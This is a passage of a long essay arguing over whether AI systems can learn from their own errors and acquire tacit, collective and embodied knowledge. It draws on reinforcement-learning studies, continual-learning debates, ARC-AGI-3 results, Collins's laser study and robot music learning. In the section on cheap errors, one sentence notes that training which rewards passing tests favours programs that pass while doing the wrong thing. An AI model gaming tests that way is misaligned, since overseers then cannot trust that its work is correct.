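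Zhu and colleagues tested how much wrong answers contribute by themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. One version of the training used only the right attempts, and another used only the wrong ones. They compared these with GRPO and PPO, two standard methods that use both, on a standard set of problems called MATH and on the 2025 AIME, a hard competition for American school students. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved in a single attempt and the percentage for which at least one of 256 attempts was right.

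| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, training on wrong attempts alone improved single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as the standard methods did. It also preserved variety, because penalizing errors leaves alternative solutions open. A model trained only on its successes gives more and more probability to the solutions it has already found and stops producing others, which is why its score at 256 attempts fell below that of the untrained model. The AIME results are less reliable than they look, because the competition has only thirty problems a year and the difference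 between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training refines knowledge the model already has and does not introduce entirely new behaviour. A second experiment supports this, using Qwen3-4B, which has one mode that reasons at length before answering and another that doesn't. Training the second mode on wrong attempts brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the first mode's 94.5%, so the ability was already in the weights. Both models had strong mathematical pretraining, and a weaker model might gain much less. The experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning can take a model past its human sources, but they do show that a model can improve by training on its own wrong attempts, without a record of anyone else's mistakes.

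A model trained by reinforcement learning gets little information from each mistake by a researcher's standards. A score of +1 or −1 carries at most one bit. In the basic method, every token of an attempt gets the same score, so if an attempt contains nine sound steps and one error, training makes all ten less likely. The error becomes distinguishable from the sound steps only over many attempts. A chemist whose reaction fails sees that the flask turned brown, measures what is in it and forms an idea of what went wrong. LLM-based systems can get similar information when they use tools. If a system runs a program it wrote and the program crashes, the system receives an error message with a line number, which it can use in the next attempt.

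### Where errors are cheap

A model can learn from attempts that each provide little information if it can make many of them quickly. Zhu and colleagues used 1,024 problems in one round of training, with eight attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts in all. A checker can compare that many answers with stored solutions in seconds. If each attempt took a month of laboratory work and one laboratory had to do them one after another, the round would take more than 680 years.

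The reply to Herrmann-Pillath is therefore strongest where software can score the output, as in mathematics problems with known answers, formal proofs, games and programs with tests. Even there the check has to be good, because a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and training that rewards passing will favour such programs as readily as correct ones.

In automated chemistry, a robot can run thousands of small reactions in parallel and measure the yield of each, so an error wastes only a few drops of solvent. In other fields, failures take longer to appear than any training schedule allows. A battery expected to last fifteen years may run for years before it fails, and the effects of a new way of teaching children to read appear when the children are older. Simulation can shorten the wait if somebody already understands the process well enough to simulate it, but the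 most important errors may then be in the simulator.

In some fields it is hard to tell whether an attempt has failed. Toniato and colleagues note that the chemistry literature often leaves unclear whether the ingredients failed to react or reacted without giving the product the chemist wanted. A historian who misreads the motives behind a treaty may never find out. If a research group abandons a good idea too early and records it as a failure, a model trained on the group's notebooks would learn to avoid that idea.

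People face the same delays, and nobody gets 8,192 tries at designing a battery. A good engineer does tolerably well with a handful of failures because she learns a lot from each one and applies it to her next project. An AI system might make up for its lack of past experience by learning the same way as soon as it is put to work. Most current systems can't do this, or can do it only in part, which is a more serious problem than the missing notebooks.

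### What a fixed network keeps

The title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives one reason to freeze a model's weights before release. If the model kept changing after its safety tests, the results would describe a system that no longer existed.

A language model doesn't permanently learn from errors made in use. If a programmer tells a coding assistant that a library crashes on her machine, the assistant can avoid that library for the rest of the afternoon, but without saved notes it will suggest it again the next day. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients remember their past but can't form new lasting memories.

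The obvious way to achieve continual learning is to keep training the network as new experience comes in, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. Learning a new skill changes the same weights that store old ones, so if a network is trained first on one task and then only on another, its performance on the first can collapse. Pretraining avoids this problem because the data are mixed together and each skill gets constant practice, whereas a stream of experience from one workplace lacks that mixture.

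### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the problem is more fundamental, at least for models that learn by imitation. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a learning program that plays the video game Breakout. It begins with random moves and improves over a million rounds as its weights change. A second network is trained on the whole history to predict each next move. Developers then freeze the second network's weights and have it carry on as the first program would.

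Byrnes argues that to imitate the first network successfully, the second would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. It would have to do this using only its activations, the temporary numbers that pass through the network while it computes. He expects it to copy the moves it has seen and to stop improving where the recording stops. He thinks an LLM is in the same position with respect to people. Its training text comes from writers who were learning all their lives, and imitating what they wrote doesn't give it their way of learning.

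Byrnes illustrates the point by imagining an LLM trained on text with all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because each sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept with another, and a reader who knows none of them can't understand it. A student's brain changes as she reads, so the same sentence makes sense to her a few weeks later. The model's weights don't change, so it would understand the sentence no better on later readings.

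Participants in the discussion call the mechanism behind this "serial depth". An LLM produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can build on the results of earlier ones, but nothing flows back down within the pass. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. Byrnes argues that a single pass cannot follow a chain of new concepts longer than the stack allows.

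The main reply is that an LLM doesn't have to do everything in a single pass. It can write down an intermediate result, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass and is available to every layer. A commenter on the post argues that a model could work out what a matrix is, write itself a good explanation and build on that, much as reasoning models already write long chains of intermediate steps. Byrnes answers that such notes only make the textbook longer, because the model would still have to understand them from scratch each time it produced a token. The commenter replies that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, but concedes that current models are bad at this and that it would be an inefficient way to teach them.

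Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that LLMs do worst in large private codebases whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his view that real understanding comes only from pretraining. They fit equally well with the weaker view that the limit is a matter of degree, because learning from context works but is less efficient and stops helping sooner.

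Another commenter thinks Byrnes is wrong to blame imitation for the limit on sequential steps. The commenter attributes the limit to the transformer design and says it would hold however a model was trained. On this view, training by imitation might produce a network that can learn, provided the network passed a rich internal state from one token to the next. If the commenter is right, a change of design could remove the obstacle.

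The scope of Byrnes's argument matters more for Herrmann-Pillath's conclusion than its details. When a reader asked whether the post was about base models or also about models after reinforcement learning, Byrnes admitted that he had moved between several claims. He also excludes any system in which ordinary software gathers new experience and retrains the network on it. He says such a system might learn continually, but the learning would come from the software around the imitator. An LLM-based system can include that software. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but he offers this as a belief, and when another commenter disputed it, he was content to wait and see.

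### Attempts at learning that lasts

Engineers are trying several approaches to this problem. The simplest is to save notes for the next session. Notes work well for facts and rules but badly for skill, much as a page of advice doesn't make someone a good surgeon. They also take up limited space in the context.

A second approach writes new material into the weights quickly. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one reader mentions Doc-to-LoRA, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in February 2026. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged, which limits the damage to old skills. Developers normally have to train these additions, but Sakana's researchers trained a second network to read a document and produce them immediately. Byrnes calls the idea cool but denies that it is real continual learning, and the additions now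 in use are too small to hold a new field of study. Another reader asks what would happen if they were as large as the model itself, and nobody in the discussion can answer.

The third approach aims to prevent forgetting, even if learning is slower. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tests two remedies on Meta's Llama models. Replay mixes some old data in with the new so that the model keeps practising old skills. Gradient alignment favours changes to the weights that help with both old and new data. The researchers trained the models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each, and found that both remedies made learning more stable and prevented forgetting. This is good evidence that a large model can learn from successive bodies of text. With so much text for each language, though, the study doesn't show that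 a model can learn from a single failed prototype, as an engineer can.

Another comment on Byrnes's post suggests treating a whole line of models as the learner, with each version benefiting from the failures of the last. In that sense ChatGPT has learned from its errors in use, but a failure that matters only to one dairy is unlikely to influence the next version.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

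ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a frozen model learns by trial and error within a session. The model has to explore an unfamiliar game without instructions, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan effective moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (revised April 2026), reports that the best score of any leading model at the release was 0.50%.

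For about six months, that looked like strong support for the view that LLM-based systems can't learn from their own mistakes. Then in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which the model can keep notes for as long as it stays in the same game.

Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up, in which OpenAI's adapter software keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, the model has to rely on the notes it chose to write. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the earlier score came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same set-up. TNW also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter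 when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its result with maximum effort in the standard set-up.

OpenAI had seen something similar with the older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept its reasoning and compressed older material to save space. OpenAI has an interest in favourable set-ups, but the weights were the same in both cases, so part of what looked like an inability to learn came from software that discarded the model's reasoning after each move.

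These results count against a strong reading of Byrnes's argument, on which a frozen network can do almost nothing with a situation it hasn't met before. They don't settle his linear algebra case, because the rules of a small game build on one another far less deeply than the ideas in a mathematical theory. They also provide little evidence about lasting learning, because in the standard set-up notes don't carry over from one game to the next. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

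## Tacit knowledge and skill

People who get better at a job over several months can seldom say everything that changed. An experienced roofer places his feet differently from an apprentice, and a good guitarist coordinates her hands without thinking about either one. Herrmann-Pillath's third reason is that no dataset contains this kind of knowledge, because it is tacit. The philosophers and sociologists who developed the idea of tacit knowledge were more careful, and their work supports him less than he assumes.

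### Ryle and Polanyi

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. He rejected the assumption that every intelligent act needs a thought before it, such as a chess player consulting a rule before applying it. Consulting a rule, he argued, is also something people do well or badly, because the player has to pick the right rule from many and see how it fits the position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of consulting, that one would need another before it, and so on without end, so people must at some point act intelligently without consulting anything.

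Lewis Carroll had made a similar point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but won't accept B. Achilles persuades him to accept a further statement, that if the first two are true then B must be true. The tortoise adds it to his list and still won't accept B. Adding statements never helps, because a person still has to draw the conclusion from them.

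Some philosophers reject Ryle's division. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that a cyclist's skill is knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. But they added that she must grasp this fact in a practical way, which someone who only reads it does not. On both their view and Ryle's, reading a manual does not give a non-cyclist the ability to ride.

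Ryle's argument shows that storing statements does not amount to having an ability, but it leaves open whether a machine can have one. A pocket calculator's circuits add without looking up statements about addition and deciding how to apply them. A neural network likewise computes with its weights rather than reading them as rules.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought that people rely on the details to perceive the whole, and lose sight of the whole when they focus on the details. A pianist who starts watching her fingers gets confused and may have to stop.

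In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the bicycle to show that even a correct rule may be no use to a learner. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards the side she is falling to, and so follows a curve. For a speed $v$ and an angle of lean $\theta$, the radius that keeps her balanced is roughly

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If she leans five degrees at 5 metres per second, she needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half the speed she needs one of about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and one who tried to apply it would be on the ground before she had finished the calculation. A computer would not have that problem.

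### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins built on this difference between people and computers. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he classified tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, may not realise that others lack it, or may not know that it matters.

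Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the properties of human bodies and brains. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle. He points out that on a small asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that a beginner could stay upright by following written instructions. On Earth, people have to learn balance through practice because their conscious thinking is too slow. Collins concludes that machines could in principle acquire this kind of knowledge.

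Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living in that society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect and what a glance or a hesitation means to them. Collins thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that machines can't acquire, at least until they take part in social life as people do.

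Herrmann-Pillath's main example, a guitarist's coordination between her hands, is mostly somatic tacit knowledge. On the account of Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge for half a century, machines could in principle acquire this kind.

### Copying a laser

The study that established Collins's reputation, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), mostly concerns relational knowledge. It followed the spread of a new gas laser between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped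 pass the technique on.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone who knew how to build one. Even a visit was often not enough. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

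In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes one thing the documents left out. The laser needed a large capacitor, which stores electric charge. Visitors to a working laboratory saw that a complicated metal frame held the capacitor close to the top electrode, and they built the same frame. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they should be, so a physicist with only the diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench. The lead to the electrode was then too long, and the laser didn't work.

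A working laboratory could also pass on stricter requirements than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the laboratory in difficulty lost six months and £2,000 because it did not know that precise machining was unnecessary.

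Scientists left some information out of the documents on purpose. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Several laboratories saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In other cases the builders themselves didn't know what mattered, and one had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it still telephoned the authors first. Collins does not claim that building from documents was impossible, since a laboratory could always reinvent the laser.

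The study is strong evidence that scientists' written instructions leave out things a reader needs, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have written those things down. Anyone, including the developers of an LLM, can now read "Keep the lead short" in an interview. Machines could therefore learn relational knowledge in principle, although it can take a long time to come out. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire by Russian physicists that nobody in the West managed to repeat until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The know-how that Herrmann-Pillath finds inside chip-making firms is probably a similar mixture of things that engineers keep secret and things they don't realise they are doing.

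### Novices with an LLM

An LLM is trained on far more text than Collins's physicists had read, and it can answer questions at any hour. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners complete practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no LLMs, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

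The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model a workflow of concern to biosecurity researchers. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedure. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. It could also hide a real benefit, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial (about 19% of one group and 40% of the other). With nine successes in total, the trial had little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing.

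They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that people with LLMs were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with LLMs moderately reducing the chance of success or greatly increasing it. The LLM group also got further through the tasks, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

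Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey practical technique better than text, which fits what Collins found among the physicists. Other results fit less well. Experts expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people normally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the LLM group managed it without one. The models were less useful in a task that depended on analysing genetic sequences, where they often gave wrong answers because they lacked propositional knowledge.

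The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures may understate how much newer ones could help a beginner. The trial also had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from learning through text and how much from the tasks themselves.

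The trial measured how well the LLMs' advice helped other people do hands-on work. The LLMs never handled any equipment themselves, so the trial also didn't test what a machine can learn to do. Similarly, a great violinist who taught only by letter would probably produce poor students, but their playing wouldn't be evidence that she couldn't play.

### Learning what nobody has stated

A machine can learn a skill without receiving it as text. In the simplest form of learning from demonstration, sensors record the situation and the expert's action at each moment. Training works as it does in pretraining, except that the network learns to predict the expert's next movement instead of the next token. Nobody has to state a rule. If the expert's movements follow some regularity, a network that captures it will predict them better, even if the expert has never noticed it.

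Networks have already learned much tacit knowledge in this way. English speakers say "a small green box" and not "a green small box", though few could give the rule, and LLMs learned the same order from text. Networks have also learned to recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example. In 2015, Google researchers described a network that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 99.63% accuracy on a standard test, slightly better than people did. They had trained it on millions of labelled photographs without describing how to recognise a face.

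The fact that people can't put a skill into words doesn't mean a machine can't learn it from data. The argument that machines can't have tacit knowledge was much stronger when programmers had to write every rule themselves. A neural network's knowledge is usually tacit too, since the engineers who trained it can't find the rule by inspecting its weights.

This reply works only if the recording includes whatever the skill depends on and the demonstrations cover enough different situations. Mistakes also build up. An imitator with a 1% chance of error at each step gets through 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. An error may put it in a situation the expert never demonstrated, because the expert rarely makes such errors, and there it is likely to make more. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that in the worst case the expected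 loss from these mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. A machine can deal with this problem by practising, as an apprentice does.

### The guitar

Herrmann-Pillath is right that a video of a guitarist leaves a lot out. The guitarist's fingers hide one another from the camera. An ordinary camera takes 25 or 30 pictures a second, so quick movements blur or fall between frames. The video also doesn't show how hard the fingers press the strings.

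Motion capture solves the first two problems. For *Synchronize Dual Hands for Physics-Based Dexterous Guitar Playing*, Xu and Wang (2024) put 19 markers on each hand of a professional guitarist and filmed him with 18 infrared cameras at 120 frames a second. They recorded about an hour of scales, chords, strumming and other techniques and released the data publicly. This was more than a year before Herrmann-Pillath's essay, which says that no dataset of this kind exists. The dataset still contains no measurements of force.

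Xu and Wang needed surprisingly little of it to train two simulated hands. They used about 40 seconds of scale practice and three seconds of strumming, and the hands learned the rest through reinforcement learning. The left hand received a piece of music as a list of strings and frets, the positions along the neck where a player presses. It then tried out movements, and a program scored how close a finger came to each target:

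$$r = 0.8\,e^{-1000d^2} + 0.2\,e^{-30d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres. A finger exactly on target scores 1, a finger one centimetre away scores 0.92, and one ten centimetres away scores 0.15. The first term makes the last few centimetres count, and the second guides a hand that is still far away. A second network learned to tell simulated movements from the guitarist's and gave the hand extra credit for moving as he did. Nobody specified which finger should press which string.

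Each hand trained for three or four days on one graphics processor and used about 800 million samples. If each sample is one of the 60 control steps the hand takes per second, this comes to about 3,700 hours of playing.

Xu and Wang next worked on the coordination between the guitarist's hands, which is exactly what Herrmann-Pillath thinks a machine can't pick up. Left hands that played a particular song almost perfectly on their own lost about 20% of their score when the right hand joined in, because the two were out of time. Xu and Wang froze both hands' networks and trained a small third one that takes in the state of both hands and adjusts each of them. Training took between one and a half and twelve hours per song.

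They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the strings played that were right, with recall $R$, the share of the right strings that were played:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

After the joint training, the hands were almost 100% accurate on most of the 25 test songs, none of which was in the recordings. The left hand did less well without practice on a particular song. It was nearly perfect on single notes, even at 150 beats a minute, but it scored below 0.5 on about a fifth of chords, where 1 is a perfect score. Most of these chords were rare or absent in training.

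The simulated playing is still a long way from classical guitar. The player uses a pick, whereas classical guitarists pluck with their fingers. The simulation doesn't model the physics of the strings, so a string counts as pressed if a finger comes within six millimetres of it, and a separate program adds the sound afterwards. Fingerstyle and vibrato are therefore impossible. The instrument is fixed in space, and the hands sometimes move abruptly in fast songs. Xu and Wang showed that a machine can learn precise timing between two hands from less than a minute of recordings and a lot of practice, but not that it can learn touch or tone, which guitar teachers spend much of a lesson on.

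Later work has mostly used other instruments. *MUSIC* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated hands whose muscles pull on tendons, as in human hands. The hands first learned to follow about ten hours of recorded movements by elite pianists, then learned pieces that were not in the recordings, with F1 scores above 0.9 on a difficult repertoire. The pattern of muscle activity resembled electrical measurements from human muscles, so the system had found something close to a human solution that no pianist could have described. However, learning a piece took about a week on one processor, and the simulated keys are either silent or sounding, so the system cannot vary loudness as a pianist does through the speed of each key.

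Learning from recordings and learning through practice each make up for a weakness in the other. According to *Tipiano* (2026), models that learn piano from motion capture alone move expressively but miss the keys, while models trained by reinforcement learning hit the keys but have no built-in reason to move naturally. *ELGAR* (2025), which generates a cellist's whole-body movements, points out that the reinforcement-learning systems control only the hands and would become much more complex if they had to control the rest of the body.

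### Real hands and real demonstrations

Physical robots play the piano far worse than simulated ones. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) reports that a single robot hand, trained mainly in simulation, could play simple tunes such as *Happy Birthday* on a real keyboard. In *HandelBot* (2026), Xie, Qi and Sadigh present what they believe is the first learning system to play a real piano with two hands.

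Their robot also learned in simulation first. When the trained network controlled the real hands directly, it scored between 5 and 29 out of 100 on five tunes. The fingers overshot their keys or got stuck on them, because real joints and keys do not behave exactly like simulated ones. The researchers then let the robot practise on the real piano for 30 to 60 minutes. One program compared each key pressed with the key intended and moved the finger sideways to correct errors. Reinforcement learning then added finer adjustments, using the keyboard's digital output to score them. The robot's score on *Twinkle Twinkle Little Star* rose from 23 to 81.

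That half hour gave the robot information that neither text nor the simulator contained. The result is still modest, since the robot used three fingers on each hand, its arms followed scripted paths, and the songs were simple.

Xie and colleagues explain why they did not train their robot on human demonstrations. People usually demonstrate a task by steering the robot through it, but nobody can steer ten robot fingers independently at playing speed. Recordings of human hands avoid this problem but create another, because a robot's hand differs in size and joints. So the skills that depend most on fine finger control are also the hardest for people to demonstrate to a robot.

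Demonstration works better when a person can operate the robot directly. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues trained a surgical robot on about 17 hours of demonstrations to carry out part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that lead to the organ. One network used images of the operation to generate short instructions in words, including corrections, and another turned them into movements. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without human help. It was slower than an expert surgeon and had to correct its own errors several times. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing.

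Housework requires less precision but is much more varied. For *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of demonstrations by household robots in roughly 100 homes, along with a larger amount of data from other robots and the web. The robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, and it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. Later in 2025, the company let a newer model practise while people stepped in to correct it. *π\*0.6* reports that this more than doubled the model's speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

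These robots give some reason to doubt Herrmann-Pillath's claim that AI can watch a master class but can't catch what passes between master and student. Much of what passes between them consists of demonstrations, attempts and corrections, and robots now learn from all three. They learn slowly by human standards and only within narrow limits, and none has come close to playing like a concert guitarist. But the obstacles engineers report are hands that aren't sensitive or flexible enough, simulators that model contact inaccurately, and too few recordings. Better engineering of the same kind could reduce each of these, so the limit on somatic knowledge looks technical. A separate objection, which would apply however well a robot played, is that it would still not think as a person does because it lacks a living body.

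### Knowledge held by a group

Collins bases his case against machines on collective knowledge. According to Keith Taber's review of his 2010 book, Collins thinks that this knowledge is located in society, where people's brains are connected somewhat like neurons in a single brain, and that individuals are parasites on it. It lets people do things that depend on interpreting a social situation, which Collins believes machines can't do.

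LLMs are a hard case for this view. In his laser paper, Collins used the algebraic symbol *x* to show that even pure mathematics depends on unstated rules. An *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and on a Tuesday as on a Monday, but a capital X may mean something else. The value of *x* changes from one equation to the next, yet people use the symbol the same way each time. Collins argued that a list of such rules would grow until it resembled a list of every use anyone had ever made of *x*, and that a student still could not learn from it how to use the symbol next time.

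LLMs learned from something very like that list, and they use *x* correctly in problems that nobody has set before. They also handle hints, politeness and irony reasonably well, though nobody could write out the rules for those either. People use this knowledge whenever they write, so a large body of text contains many examples of it. In Collins's terms, an LLM may be another parasite on what society knows. His argument also requires that only members of a society can draw on its knowledge in this way, and the performance of LLMs counts against that.

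His view is more convincing for customs that leave few traces in writing, such as how close to stand to a stranger or when a cyclist can trust a driver to give way. It is also more convincing because customs change. People keep up because they live among others who correct them, often with just a look, whereas a model with fixed weights has the customs of its training data. To keep up, it would have to learn continually from the people around it, which today's systems do badly. But this again seems to be a limit on how they learn, not on what a machine could ever know.

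Herrmann-Pillath partly concedes the point. Near the end of the essay, he writes that AI might develop its own forms of sociality, which he considers essential to human learning, and he imagines AI bots whose conversations produce a new kind of intelligence. Such a group could have its own collective knowledge, but bots that talked only to each other would have no way to learn when people's collective knowledge had changed.

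## Whether intelligence needs a body

Herrmann-Pillath's fourth reason is that those bots have no human body. He would deny that they could think as people do even if engineers gave them cameras, microphones and wheels. He holds that the body is part of thinking itself, so a machine without one would think differently from a person even if it had all the same information and used every word correctly. This goes further than two other claims with which it is easily confused. One is that a body supplies information. A child who plays with wet sand, for example, learns things about it that no book mentions. The other is that a body gives words their meaning, so that "wet" means something to a person who has walked home in the rain, but nothing to a network that has only processed the word among other words.

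The evidence for each claim is different, and someone can accept one of them and reject the rest.

### The body as part of thinking

Herrmann-Pillath denies that human thinking could go on in a "brain in the vat" that receives data but is cut off from its body. He appeals to modern neuroscience, especially the more radical work on embodied cognition, but doesn't say which writers he means.

The founding book of this tradition is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued that perception and action develop together, and that what an animal perceives depends on what its body can do. Most cognitive scientists at the time thought instead that the brain builds an internal model of the world, computes what to do and sends commands to the muscles.

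Some who argue that intelligence needs a body cite an experiment with kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963). The kittens grew up in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a lighted carousel. One kitten of each pair walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same. The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. The riders didn't, although they soon recovered once they could walk about in the light.

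Anthony Chemero went further in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009). He argued that psychologists can explain intelligent behaviour without internal models, by describing the brain, the body and its surroundings as one changing system. For example, a fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed. This is easier than estimating the ball's speed and direction, calculating where it will land and running there.

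Suppose the ball comes straight towards her, and ignore air resistance. If the ball is in the air for a time $T$, its height at time $t$ is $\tfrac12 g t (T-t)$. If she is standing where it will land, its horizontal distance from her is $v(T-t)$, where $v$ is its horizontal speed. Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle at which she looks up:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac12\, g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}.$$

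The tangent therefore grows at a steady rate. Its growth speeds up if she is too far forward and slows down if she is too far back. By running so that the growth stays steady, she can reach the right place without working out where it is. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed fielders and found that they run this way.

The main opposing view in philosophy is functionalism, which holds that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of what causes it and what it causes. The system can be made of any material as long as it has the right organisation. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably be in pain although its brain is very unlike ours.

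A functionalist can accept the fielder example in full. Her running does replace part of a calculation, but a robot with a camera and legs could follow the same rule, which is itself a short computation. In *Pressing the Flesh* (2008), the philosopher Andy Clark distinguishes two things people mean when they say the body matters to thought. The body may play a part that other equipment could also play, or it may contribute something that nothing else could. The fielder is evidence only for the first claim. Herrmann-Pillath needs the second, stronger claim, since he thinks a robot would have to reproduce the human body.

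Herrmann-Pillath's best candidates are hormones and the other fluids that keep changing how nerves work. If adrenaline makes a frightened person notice threats sooner and remember them better, a program could contain a quantity that rises in danger and has the same two effects. He could answer that a real hormone has many effects at once, all over the body, and that no programmer could list them all. That would make a faithful copy of a person very hard to build, but it wouldn't show that intelligence requires all those effects, and some of them may well hinder clear thinking.

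The two sides disagree in a similar way about the brain in a vat. Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argued in 2011 that, to keep the brain thinking normally, a vat would have to regulate its chemistry and respond to its signals from moment to moment as well as deliver data, so it would amount to a substitute body. A functionalist can agree, and add that a substitute body need not be alive. Herrmann-Pillath is probably right that a human brain fed nothing but data would stop working properly, but the brain evolved inside a body, and a computer chip has different needs.

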